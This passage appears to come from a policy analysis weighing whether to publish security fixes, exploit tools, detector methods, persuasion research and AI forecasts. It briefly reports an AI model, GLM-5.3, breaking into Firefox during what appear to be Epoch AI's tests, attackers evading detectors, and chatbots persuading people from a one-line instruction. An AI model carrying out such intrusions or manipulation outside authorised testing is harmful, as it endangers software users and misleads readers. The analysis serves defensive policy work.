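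Detectors fall between software and people in how easily harm can be repaired. A platform can replace a detector that attackers have learned to evade, just as a company can replace a faulty program, but it can't undo the effects of manipulative posts that people have already read. The harm from machine forecasters depends less on whether it can be repaired than on whether rival governments share the forecast.

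### Choices that could change the result

The strongest evidence is for getting fixes installed faster. If attackers can build exploits from 44% of fixes and would have found 6% of the flaws on their own, publishing fixes helps only when fewer than about 14% of systems are unpatched at the time of the attack. Browsers can reach that level. But releasing updates more often is not enough, since GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox while Mozilla was shipping them every week. It is also unclear how to get hospitals and factories to patch faster, and Verizon's figures show them falling behind.

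The evidence for funding fixes as well as discoveries is nearly as strong. Project Glasswing's backlog of unfixed reports shows that fixes lag behind discoveries. Nobody has yet compared projects that got help with similar ones that didn't, so the number of attacks this help prevents is unknown.

Developers could also keep a fix private until users can install it. Rescorla noted in 2004 that the calculation might change if makers could repair flaws without revealing them. He thought this was generally impossible for open-source programs, and mentioned rumors that attackers were already studying updates to work out what had changed. AI has since made such study quick, so secrecy would protect users only until the release. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox are good evidence that even that limited protection would help.

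Giving defenders a strong model first is reasonable on the present evidence, but the benefit depends on which defenders get it. Mozilla used its head start well, but a project gains little from a head start if it lacks the staff to act on it.

It is harder to judge whether developers should publish complete attack tools. Attackers have used such tools, which is stronger evidence of harm than exists for any other kind of defensive research. But nobody knows how much of that harm would have happened without them. The case for withholding working code is still stronger than the case for withholding ideas.

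The evidence on detectors comes only from experiments, but it gives platforms good reason to keep their actual filters private. Withholding methods from persuasion research would probably have little effect, since commercial chatbots already persuade well when given a one-line instruction.

The evidence is weakest for forecasts of AI progress. In the race models, publishing who is ahead can make developers either more or less careful. Forecasters would lose little by leaving out comparisons between countries, but no study has shown that a forecast made any government or company more or less careful.
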